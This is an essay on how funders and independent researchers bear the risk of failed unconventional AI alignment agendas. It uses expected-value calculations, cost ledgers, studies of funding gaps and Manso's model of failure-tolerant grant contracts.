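# Career risk and failure tolerance in unconventional AI alignment research

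## Why a funder can absorb failures that a researcher cannot

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what the people who build and use them intend. The work ranges from experiments on current models to mathematics about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers disagree about what the problem is, and therefore about what would count as progress. Each view of the problem is an alignment framing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a fairly established one in *Our priority research areas*. The institute asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them at all.

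A framing is unconventional if few established researchers, funders or employers work within it. Agent foundations, for example, treats alignment as a gap in the mathematical theory of what it means to pursue a goal. Another is Scientist AI, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes as a proposal to build systems that explain observations and answer questions but do not act in the world to pursue goals. A research agenda is a planned line of work, usually lasting years, that follows from a framing. If the framing is mistaken, the agenda can fail even if the researcher carries it out well.

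### Who pays for the work

Foundations supply much of the money. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

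Smaller funds make smaller grants, often to individuals. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, but the British government has shown more. A coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects through the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. ARIA, a British research agency, funds a mathematical approach to AI safety and lists the teams in *Funded projects*. AI companies employ many alignment researchers directly and sometimes support outsiders. For example, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its own platform in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

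Who funds the work matters most to independent researchers, who live on grants and have no employer or university post. A company scientist whose project fails usually still has a job the next month, while an independent researcher has only what remains of the grant.

### Hits-based giving

Several of these funders expect many of their projects to fail. Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on what he called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts a high rate of failure because it expects a few large successes to make up for the failures.

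Karnofsky compared two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other would have a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value (the average result, weighted by probability) of 500 deaths prevented, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail, provided the possible gain was big enough.

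Karnofsky therefore did not want to require strong evidence before making a grant, seek a high probability of success, or defer to expert opinion. A funder who insisted on these things would mostly back ideas that already had support. His ideal grant came with few or no conditions and went to a person whose unusual approach few others appreciated, which comes close to describing a researcher with an unconventional framing. His evidence was mainly historical: the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He conceded in a footnote that such a list may suffer from survivorship bias, since it leaves out gambles that failed.

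The foundation still follows this approach, but somewhat more cautiously. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, keeps the two-grant comparison and the willingness to fund work with a high risk of failure. But the foundation now suspects that its estimates tend to be optimistic, which it considers a practical reason to favor safer grants in some cases. It expects many grants to perform roughly as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It also names disappointments, such as its grants for gene-drive research against malaria, which have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives.

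The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the 2016 position. EA Funds launched it with about $1 million in seed money in August 2026, as the older Long-Term Future Fund closed. In the launch post, Lowe Lundin, who heads the fund, described its money as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure" and told donors to expect most grants to return little or nothing. Lundin suggested that donors who cannot accept this might have a good reason to give elsewhere.

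"Tolerant of failure" here describes how the fund regards its portfolio. A stronger form of tolerance would be a commitment not to cut a researcher's pay, support or standing because of poor early results. Lundin's post contains no such commitment, and a fund can sincerely accept that most of its grants will fail and still not make one.

### Twenty grants and one career

Suppose a funder makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real success rates. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the funder has about an 88% chance of at least one success and will see two on average. A researcher who works on only one of these projects has a 10% chance of success.

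A researcher working on one of those 20 agendas has a 10% chance. Trying again helps only slowly:

| Independent bets, each with a 10% chance | Chance of no success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 7 | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

If an agenda takes three years, a researcher needs 21 years to get slightly better than even odds of a single success, and 60 years to match the funder's odds. The funder reaches those odds in three years by running its 20 bets at the same time.

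The closest measured parallel comes from start-up companies, where an investor holds many firms and a founder usually has one. Hall and Woodward (2010) studied founders with venture capital backing and found that they received $5.8 million on average when their companies went public or found a buyer. Almost three-quarters received nothing. In an earlier version of the study, *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, where the average was $4.4 million, they calculated that a moderately cautious founder with less than $0.7 million in assets would have been better off in a salaried job. (By "moderately cautious" I mean a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two. Someone with that coefficient would value a coin toss between ending up with $50,000 and ending up with $150,000 at $75,000, not at the average of $100,000.)

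The comparison between researchers and startup founders holds only in part. A researcher on a grant is paid while the work lasts, so a failed agenda does not mean years without income. But a researcher who solves part of the alignment problem gets no equivalent of a successful founder's stake in the company, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Where the example flatters the funder

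Real agendas are not independent. Suppose that all 20 depend on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, and that each agenda succeeds 20% of the time if the assumption is true and never if it is false. Each grant still has a 10% chance of success, and the funder still expects two successes. But the chance of at least one success drops from 88% to 49%. If the 20 agendas always succeeded or failed together, the funder would have a 10% chance of any success, the same as the researcher.

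There is some reason to expect this in alignment. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model shared nearly all their weak points. All three depend on the same standard training process and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. It was theoretical, and it concerned safeguards failing in use, not research projects failing to deliver. Still, projects to develop those safeguards would plausibly depend on the same assumptions.

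*Beyond Picking Winners* (Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model to 9,255 venture capital deals and found that correlation between deals barely changed the expected number of successes but made modest outcomes less common and extreme ones more common. A funder cannot remove this correlation just by funding projects with different labels. Three alignment agendas with different names, for example, may all depend on the assumption that future systems will resemble today's language models. In the simulations in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026), the portfolio that looked most diversified was not always the least correlated.

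This gives a funder a reason to want unconventional framings in particular. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even over techniques that are individually more reliable. A funder who follows that advice improves the portfolio by asking a researcher to take on a project that is more likely to fail, and that researcher gets none of the benefit of diversification.

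The 10% figure may also be too high. Liang and colleagues note that about 9% of the deals in their data succeeded, but that this overstates the rate across all early-stage deals, which is closer to 2%, because successful deals are more likely to leave a visible record. At 2%, a funder with 20 independent grants has only a 33% chance of any success, and would need about 105 grants to raise that chance back to 88%. Small funds cannot make that many. A fund with $1 million that gave $150,000 at a time could make six grants, and even if each had a 10% chance of success, it is more likely than not that all six would fail.

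A success may also go unrecognized. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that philanthropy usually has no quick measure of performance and that deciding whether a grant is going well takes a good deal of subjective judgment. If a funder recognized only half of the successes in the 20-grant example, its chance of seeing at least one would be 64%. The researcher's chance of a recognized success would be 5%, and an unrecognized success does little for the next application.

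Finally, funders can run short of money at the same time. Stan reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since done so. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so that a crash in AI valuations would hit many of them together. A researcher who loses a grant in such a year may find no other funder.

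### The idea's risk and the person's risk

The risk that an idea is wrong is separate from the risk that the person who tested it suffers for having done so. Grant terms cannot make a false framing true, but they can change what happens to the researcher afterwards. Suppose an agenda has a 90% chance of failure, and half of such failures push the researcher out of the field. The researcher then faces a 45% chance of leaving. If better terms cut that half to a tenth, the chance of leaving falls to 9%, while the idea remains just as likely to fail. An idea can also turn out to be right long after its author has left for other work.

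People in the field disagree about how badly current incentives treat such researchers. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wrote that both jobs and funding are biased against ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, agreed about jobs but not about funding, and thought the forum's readers were already too credulous about novel ambitious directions. Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger safety guarantees, though he did not think this settled the question.

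I find Nadeau's figure good evidence that money for some ambitious work exists.

It says less about the terms of that money or what happens to a grantee whose agenda fails. In his reply to Shlegeris, Braun described a cost that remains even with funding. He guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company.

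Most of a researcher's risk comes from three sources, the first of which is short grants. A small grant may fund only months of work on an agenda that could take years, so the researcher has to look for the next grant before having much to show. Lundin acknowledged that applicants who cannot get funding in time may choose a PhD or a safer job instead.

Failure can also leave a researcher with weak credentials. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records because it expects past performance to predict future results. This is sensible for a funder choosing among strangers, but someone who spent three years finding out that an approach does not work may have little that such a funder would count as a track record. Risky projects may also fare worse when grants come up for renewal.

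The remaining difficulty is the pressure on researchers, while the work is still under way, to produce legible output, meaning work whose quality an outsider can judge quickly, such as a conference paper or a benchmark result. One commenter in Braun's thread guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals, and that most of those people had strong opinions and favored directions of their own. Karnofsky saw a similar pressure inside foundations, where staff often recommend the grants they can easily justify over the ones they think best. Coefficient Giving's policy welcomes ideas that look strange or lack expert support, but it also tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs." A researcher with an unconventional framing can meet that second condition by setting aside part of each year for papers that outsiders will recognize, but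 this leaves less time for the agenda the grant was meant to support.

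## Working out what a failed agenda costs the researcher

A researcher can estimate the cost of failure before accepting a grant. The estimate needs something to compare against, usually the job the researcher would otherwise hold and what it would pay over the next few years. The procedure is then to list what a failed agenda would take away:

1. Pay forgone during the grant: the other job's monthly pay minus the monthly income from the grant, times the number of months.
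2. The unpaid gap afterwards: the months between the last grant payment and the next paycheck, at the other job's full pay.
3. Missing papers and references: whatever the next employer or funder will ask to see that the agenda would not produce if it failed.
4. Skills that do not transfer: the time spent learning things that only this agenda uses.
5. Time lost on another career: missed promotions, contacts gone cold, and knowledge gone stale.

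Pay and the gap between jobs are already measured in money. The other costs usually show up later as a longer job search or a lower salary, so the researcher can count them as extra months without pay or as a percentage off the next job's pay.

### A worked ledger

One starting point is the pay offered by the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. In 2023 one of its guest managers wrote that the fund was often keen to give people about six months to try alignment research at 70% of what they could earn in industry, with more support if they did well. The discount was mainly meant to deter people who only wanted the money. It varied with earning power, so someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70%, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full amount or more.

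Suppose a researcher gives up a $150,000 salary, or $12,500 a month, for six months on those terms and then needs four months to find work. Suppose also that the old employer's benefits and payroll taxes were worth 20% of salary and the grant does not replace them. All of these figures except the 70% are illustrative.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay forgone during the grant | 6 months × $12,500 × 30% | $22,500 |
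| Unpaid search afterwards | 4 months × $12,500 | $50,000 |
| Lost benefits and payroll taxes | 10 months × $12,500 × 20% | $25,000 |
| Total | | $97,500 |

The gap costs more than twice as much as the pay cut. At 70% pay, the gap costs more than the pay cut if the search lasts longer than 1.8 months after a six-month grant, or 3.6 months after a one-year grant. Grantees in the United States also usually lack the unemployment insurance that an employee could claim after losing a job.

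The ledger is for a researcher who has no job or funding lined up when the grant ends. A researcher who puts the chance of that at 50% should count half the cost of the gap, or $25,000, which is still more than the pay cut. Raising this grantee's pay from 70% to 100% would cost the funder $22,500. The funder could instead reserve that money for an exit grant, a final payment that gives a grantee time to find other work. It would cover about two and a half months of job searching at the 70% rate, and the funder would spend it only on grantees who needed it.

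### Short gaps and lasting losses

The ledger assigns the same cost to every unpaid month, but the best evidence on funding gaps suggests that even a short one can do lasting damage. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the tax and earnings records of the people whose salaries those grants paid. It compared laboratories whose renewal money arrived on time with laboratories whose money came more than 30 days late. The NIH renewed all of these grants, so the delays did not mean it had judged the projects failures.

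In laboratories with a single major grant, a delay in renewing it made staff about 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, an increase of roughly 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Graduate students and postdocs suffered most, while professors, whose universities had longer commitments to them, kept their jobs. Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, perhaps because people start looking for other work as soon as the money stops. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the renewal came through.

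An independent alignment researcher with one funder is in a similar position to a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory, because nobody else is obliged to pay either of them. The effect of losing that funding may differ in size, though. The job market for biomedical skills is narrower than the one for programming, and a researcher who can train language models may find paid work faster.

Biomedicine also gives a rough idea of how often researchers fail to win another grant. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who won their first major grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had not won new funding of the same kind. These scientists had university posts and conventional records. I expect an independent researcher with an unconventional framing to do worse, though nobody seems to have published the equivalent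 figure for alignment.

### Accounts from people who tried

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020) is one of the more complete accounts of an attempt that did not work out. It describes Richard Möhn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He began in 2016 as a research student, running experiments on interrupting reinforcement learners (programs that learn by trial and error), and then supported himself with part-time work. He wrote code partly to persuade one organization to hire him, and contributed to another's software after it had turned him down. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. When that funding ended, Möhn applied to two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, accepted him and chose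 his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to live on during the program.

Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding. The nine funded months were less than a fifth of the four years, so counting only the grant would leave out most of what the attempt cost him.

Möhn blamed mainly himself. He thought he should have spent the first two years studying machine learning instead of trying to produce results and get hired. He later added that he should have kept his projects in one area, so that each built on the last. He had also made few contacts who could vouch for him. These problems match the missing references and untransferable skills in the ledger, although he still had a good fallback in software development. His account contains little about what happens when a framing proves wrong, because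 his money ran out before he could test his agenda much. He did not think the years were wasted, and he seems to have come back in another role. A profile line beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* now points to AI safety projects that "we're sponsoring" through an organization called Ashgro.

A failed agenda has different consequences for a researcher in mid-career. In 2022 a user of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked whether living on research grants was compatible with any job security. The user thought a one-year grant might suit a recent graduate, but wondered how someone raising a family would handle health insurance and retirement savings, and whether anyone really expected to win a new grant every year for the rest of a career.

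A researcher who had lived on a series of grants replied that a first grant should make the second easier to get, and that if it did not, the grantee could go back to applying for their old kind of job. A grantmaker disagreed that the first grant should make the second easier to get. Funders sometimes back a newcomer with perhaps a 20% chance of being excellent to find out whether they are, and such a grantee should not count on renewal. The researcher also thought funding for the whole field was unlikely to get worse soon, but the FTX Future Fund, one of the funders in the original question, collapsed that November.

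Another alignment researcher was more pessimistic, estimating in a forum comment that a newcomer needs about a year of study before a year-long project, and that two years away can make it almost impossible to return to a previous career. This probably overstates the risk for a programmer, but it is more plausible for someone who leaves a tenure-track post or a profession with strict entry requirements.

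### Raising the floor or raising the prize

Once researchers have an idea of what they would lose by failing, they can work out what terms would make the risk worth taking. In an illustrative case, a safe career is worth 100 units of lifetime resources. The agenda has a 10% chance of success, which would be worth 200, and a 90% chance of failure, which would leave the researcher with 80.

The expected value is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 80 = 92, so even someone indifferent to risk would turn the offer down. Most people also dislike risk. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources adds the same satisfaction, so falling from 100 to 50 is as bad as rising from 100 to 200 is good. For a researcher with these preferences, the gamble is worth about as much as a certain 88.

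The funder can improve the offer by making failure less costly or by making success more rewarding. To find the lowest acceptable payoff after failure, *F*, set the gamble equal to the safe career:

0.1 × ln(200) + 0.9 × ln(*F*) = ln(100)

This gives an *F* of about 93. Leaving failure at 80 and solving for the prize instead gives about 745.

| Offer | Payoff if the agenda succeeds | Payoff if it fails | Expected extra cost to the funder |
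|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Higher floor | 200 | 93 | about 11 |
| Higher prize | 745 | 80 | about 55 |

Raising the floor costs about a fifth as much as raising the prize. For a researcher indifferent to risk, both would cost 8 units, so the difference comes entirely from caution. Raising the prize costs more because it adds money when the researcher already has plenty, rather than when they are short of it. The floor does not have to remove the whole loss, since a researcher who fails still ends up 7 units worse off than in the safe career.

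The result depends heavily on how bad failure is. If failure leaves the researcher with 60, the floor must still rise to 93, at an expected cost of about 29, compared with about 970 for persuading the same person with a prize alone. In Hall and Woodward's main calculation, founders have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, whereas logarithmic utility corresponds to one. No prize would be big enough to persuade a researcher that cautious, even in the original example. A researcher with logarithmic utility would also accept the original offer if the chance of success were about 24% or higher.

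This calculation mainly leaves out effort. A floor pays people who fail whether or not they worked hard, and a funder may not be able to tell which did. Suppose that working hard doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%. Under the original offer, the researcher would give up as much as 4.5% of lifetime resources for that improvement. With the higher floor this falls to 3.8%, and with the higher prize it rises to nearly 11%. So in this example the higher floor slightly weakens the incentive to work hard, while the higher prize strengthens it a lot.

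Venture capitalists mostly rely on a large reward for success. In a December 2008 draft of their study, Hall and Woodward explain that investors cannot specify or monitor how hard founders work, so they pay them a low salary and a share of the company's eventual sale price. The low salary also discourages founders who do not believe in their own ideas. Hall and Woodward considered contracts with a higher salary and a capped payout, but thought they were rare and apparently not viable. This is a serious objection to generous income floors, but it is weaker for alignment research because a successful agenda has no sale price on which to base a reward.

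The calculation also leaves out savings and nonfinancial motives. Hall and Woodward's draft valued the chance to found a company at $3.6 million for someone indifferent to risk and at $0.7 million for a mildly cautious person with $100,000 in savings. They inferred that founders tend to be wealthier and less averse to risk. Some alignment researchers will accept bad terms because they think the work matters, but a funder who relies on this will tend to get researchers who can afford those terms.

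### What happens to people after they fail

The calculation assumed that failure leaves a researcher worse off, but there is some evidence against this. Manso (2014) argued in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* that earlier studies made self-employment look worse than it is because they compared earnings at a single point in time, which missed the value of being able to try an idea and drop it. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, Manso used data from 1980 to 2012 on 5,415 people in a US survey that has followed the same people since 1979. About 52% of spells of self-employment in the sample lasted less than two years.

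Alsever (2016) reports in *The Unexpected Payoff of Failure* that people who gave up a business within two years took no pay cut when they returned to a salaried job. Those who lasted longer went on to earn 10% to 20% more than their peers. Survivorship probably explains much of the second result, since people tend to keep a business going when it is doing well. The first result is more relevant here because it covers many of the attempts that went badly.

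By contrast, *The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship* (Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson, 2022) found a lasting loss of earnings in Belgium. It compared 16,542 people who had returned from self-employment with employees who had started out with similar pay and characteristics. Five years after returning, the former entrepreneurs still earned 27% less. About 60% of the gap came from shorter hours, which Mahieu and colleagues think people chose. The rest came from lower wage rates, which they attribute to employers' doubts about people whose businesses appeared to have failed. The loss was largest for people whose businesses had done worse than their earlier careers would have suggested.

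The two countries may differ. Manso warned that the American results might not hold in places where failed entrepreneurs carry a stigma, and Mahieu and colleagues cite a Danish study that found no lasting loss for young entrepreneurs but a persistent one for older ones. Lower pay in the next job is therefore the most uncertain cost. The Belgian wage rate was about 11% lower a year after the return and had hardly recovered after five. On a $150,000 salary, that would come to $82,500 over five years, more than the cost of the unpaid search, while Manso's figures would imply no loss.

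*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed the funding threshold for the NIH's main research grant between 1990 and 2005 with 561 who narrowly cleared it. The two groups were similar beforehand on all 11 characteristics measured, including past publications and citations. The winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

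Scientists who narrowly missed NIH funding had, on average, a 12.6% chance of leaving the NIH system for good within ten years. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of papers published in the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. They also published about as many papers as the winners, with less money.

Survivorship is the obvious explanation, because if the weakest of the unsuccessful applicants quit, the rest will look better on average. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group stayed ahead. This makes it more likely that the setback itself improved the work of those who continued, but it doesn't show any benefit for those who left. Some of them may have taken well-paid jobs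 elsewhere, and people who leave the NIH system don't necessarily leave science.

The 12.6% is far below the 50% chance of leaving the field used in the earlier illustration, but the setback was also much milder. These scientists lost a competition before doing the work, and most presumably still had a university job, whereas a researcher whose idea turns out to be wrong after three years has also lost that time.

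For alignment itself, there is only an informed guess about how long it takes to find paid work. Open Philanthropy had a program that paid people to study or try out a new direction, usually for less than a year and without renewal. A member of the team that ran it guessed that most grantees found paid positions within a year. That is encouraging, but these people were mostly preparing for existing jobs, and a year is a long time to go without pay when even a four-month search was the largest item in the ledger.

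### Fallbacks in 2026

A researcher's fallback when a grant ends depends on what other people will pay for. Researchers who run experiments on language models are in a good position because AI companies want those skills. Braun's guess about what Steven Byrnes could earn at an AI company suggests that an unconventional framing need not rule out a job there, although Byrnes has had years to build a reputation.

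Theorists have more to worry about, because the natural fallback from agent foundations has often been academic mathematics or theoretical computer science, and that route has become much less certain. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of the respondents expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, 6.9% expected the opposite, and 81% had considered changing their plans.

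The survey measured expectations rather than actual hiring, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. It spread through departmental email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came in before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so opinions may well be gloomier now. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety. If many mathematicians do the same, theorists could face more competition for grants just as their fallback gets weaker.

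AI may also change how much a thin publication record hurts a researcher's career. One respondent feared that employers would start to expect dozens of papers, produced quickly by people who did not fully understand them. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, but they propose that hiring committees give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examination instead of treating papers alone as decisive. That would help a theorist who understood a failed agenda deeply but had published little about it. It is still only a proposal, so a researcher choosing an agenda in 2026 should probably assume that papers still count.

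### Preparing before the grant starts

The most direct protection is runway, the number of months a person can live on savings and promised money. The researcher in the ledger has a grant that pays $8,750 a month. If living costs are $6,000 a month, six months of the grant leave $16,500, ignoring tax, which is enough for less than three months. A four-month search needs $24,000, so the researcher should start with at least $7,500 in savings, or $31,500 to cover an eight-month search.

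Starting the search two months before the grant ends could halve the gap and save $25,000, but it would overlap with a third of the research time. This is one reason to ask for two or three years of funding. It also helps to keep the old job until the grant is final, as the grantee who answered the EA Forum question did, and to stay on good terms with the employer. Mahieu and colleagues excluded people who returned to their former employer from their sample because earlier work had found no wage penalty for them. A formal right to return, such as job-protected leave, would be better still.

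A second funder helps too. Tham and colleagues found no effect of late funding on jobs or earnings in laboratories with more than one major grant. For an independent researcher, the second source could be a smaller grant or a part-time contract. A second source protects less if both funders depend on the same donors.

The researcher can also keep one marketable line of work going alongside the agenda. This works best when the two share skills. For example, someone developing a new theory of how goals form in neural networks could publish experiments on existing models, and would have code and papers to show an employer if the theory failed. One day a week on such work takes up about five weeks of a six-month grant, so the researcher should agree on it with the funder beforehand.

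## Writing grant terms that do not punish early failure

A funder can protect a researcher more directly by stating in the grant agreement what happens if the first results are poor. Many funders offer a short grant and renew it if the results look good. That works well when results depend mainly on effort, but it gives researchers a reason to drop untested ideas. Manso (2011) explained why with a small mathematical model in *Motivating Innovation*. Manso wrote mostly about shareholders and managers, but the model fits funders and researchers just as well.

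### A model with two periods

The work lasts two periods, such as two years, and each period ends in success or failure. In each one, the researcher can use a known method, try a new one, or do very little. Everyone knows how often the known method works, but someone has to try the new one to find out how often it does. The new method seems less likely to succeed at first, but a single success would make it seem more likely to succeed than the known one. The funder sees the results but not what the researcher did to get them.

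For an alignment researcher, the known method might be writing another paper on an established kind of safety test, while the new method might be making a first attempt at a result within an unconventional framing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the known method succeeds 60% of the time. The new method has a 45% chance of being one that always works and a 55% chance of being one that never does. A researcher who uses the known method twice can expect 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 successes. A researcher who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it works, and goes back to the known method if it fails. That gives:

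0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23

So exploring is slightly better, even though the new method is less likely to work on the first attempt. The explorer who fails has learned something and still has a period left to use the known method.

If the first failure ends support, an explorer whose method fails gets no second period, so exploring yields only 0.45 × 2 = 0.90. The rule also reduces the yield from using the known method, which fails 40% of the time, but by less, to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96.

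| | Explore | Use the known method |
|---|---|---|
| Support continues after a failure | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| First failure ends support | 0.90 | 0.96 |

A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will now avoid the idea, even though the funder has changed nothing about it. With these numbers, if support continues after a failure, exploring is worthwhile when the new method has at least a 43% chance of working. That threshold rises to 48% if a failure ends support.

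Unconventional alignment agendas probably have worse odds than that. If a new method has a 10% chance of success and support continues after a failure, exploring makes sense only if a success with it is worth at least 3.3 times as much to the researcher as an ordinary one. If support ends after a failure, it has to be worth 4.8 times as much. Manso notes that a longer horizon strengthens the case for exploring, because the researcher has more time to use what the first attempt revealed. With five periods instead of two, and successes of equal value, a 23% chance would be enough.

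### What the funder should reward

Since the funder cannot see which method the researcher chose, it has to infer this from the results. In the example, the two kinds of researcher produce these results:

| Result | Researcher who explores | Researcher who plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 45% | 36% |
| Success, then failure | 0% | 24% |
| Failure, then success | 33% | 24% |
| Failure, then failure | 22% | 16% |

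An explorer is 1.25 times as likely as a cautious researcher to succeed twice, but 1.375 times as likely to fail first. An early failure is therefore better evidence of exploring than two successes are. In cases like this, Manso finds that the cheapest contract may pay for early failure if the known method is tempting enough. A success followed by a failure is the strongest evidence against exploring, because a new method that worked once would have worked again. Someone who fails twice can therefore earn more than someone who succeeds first and then fails.

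A researcher who does nothing also fails, so the contract pays nothing for a failure in the second period and pays the most for two successes. It pays nothing extra for an early success on its own, because the known method is the easiest way to get one.

Under the model, grant terms should therefore combine tolerance of early failure with a reward for long-run success, and provide timely feedback. A researcher who never learns that the first attempt failed cannot switch back to the known method, so exploring yields 0.90, the same as if the funder had ended the grant. A grant that covers only one named project has the same effect, because the researcher cannot use the money for anything else after learning that the method has failed.

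Threatening to end support can sometimes be useful even when the funder wants exploration. The threat discourages both idleness and exploration, and Manso finds that it can help if idleness is the bigger danger. Someone who took a pay cut to pursue an unusual idea seems more likely to retreat to safe papers than to be idle, but a funder may know too little about a newcomer to be sure.

Alignment funders also have an advantage over the funder in the model, because they can ask to see notes, code and failed attempts. Manso considers this case too, and finds that the funder should pay more for the work itself when it can see more clearly what the researcher did, but should still reward results unless it can see everything.

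### Why the funder has to commit itself

Suppose a funder promises to continue supporting a researcher after a failure, and the researcher tries a new method that fails. Now that the funder knows the method does not work, keeping the promise only buys a period of ordinary work, and someone else may have a better use for the money.

Suppose the funder always renews a researcher who succeeds, and after a failure it could give the second period's money to a new applicant who would produce 0.65 successes on average.

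| After a failure, the funder | The researcher | Expected successes for the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Continues, as promised | Explores | 1.23 |
| Stops, to the researcher's surprise | Explores | 1.26 |
| Stops, as the researcher expected | Plays safe | 1.22 |

The funder does best by promising not to punish early failure and then breaking that promise, but only while researchers don't expect it. Researchers talk to each other, and once they expect the promise to be broken, they choose safer projects and the funder ends up with less than if it had kept its word. The difference is small here, but the funder faces the same temptation every time a grant fails.

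Manso shows that a series of one-period contracts cannot solve this problem as cheaply as one long contract, and sometimes cannot solve it at all. If the funder pays for success in the first period, the researcher uses the known method, and if it pays for failure, the researcher does nothing. With a long contract, the funder can wait for the second period's results before paying the main reward. For routine work, short contracts do just as well.

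A funder can commit to tolerating early failure through a binding contract, as with academic tenure, or through a reputation for keeping its word. Grantees may not believe an informal commitment, as happened with employees in a case that Manso takes from the business scholar Stefan Thomke. Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and told the team in charge that 30% of its experiments should fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted," the team's leader explained.

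### What the promise costs

A funder that promises to tolerate early failure gives up the right to stop funding the project, and sometimes that right is worth more than the exploration it prevents. In the example, if the new applicant would produce more than 0.675 successes instead of 0.65, the funder does better by making no promise, even though its researchers will choose safer projects.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, take this objection further. They agree that tolerance encourages people to try new things, but argue that investors who commit to tolerating failure will choose less radical projects, because the more experimental a project is, the more an investor wants to be able to abandon it. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) add that the right to abandon a project becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper. An alignment fund could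 have the same problem if it adopted generous terms but gave them only to people with safe proposals.

Promising researchers two years of pay can greatly reduce the number of successes a small fund can expect. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fund has $4 million and pays each researcher $100,000 a year, and that each agenda has a 10% chance of success. The fund could promise two years to 20 people and expect two successes. If it instead stopped paying everyone who had not succeeded after one year, it could start 36 grants and expect 3.6 successes.

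Stopping early looks much better on these numbers, but they assume that every good agenda can be recognized within a year. If half of the agendas that would eventually succeed still look like failures after a year, the fund could start 38 grants but would expect only 1.9 successes. That estimate excludes the effect of researchers switching to safer work because they fear losing the grant. Early stopping therefore makes sense when a quick test can settle whether an idea works, as in some experiments on current models, but less so for a new mathematical theory of agency, where a year's results may reveal very little.

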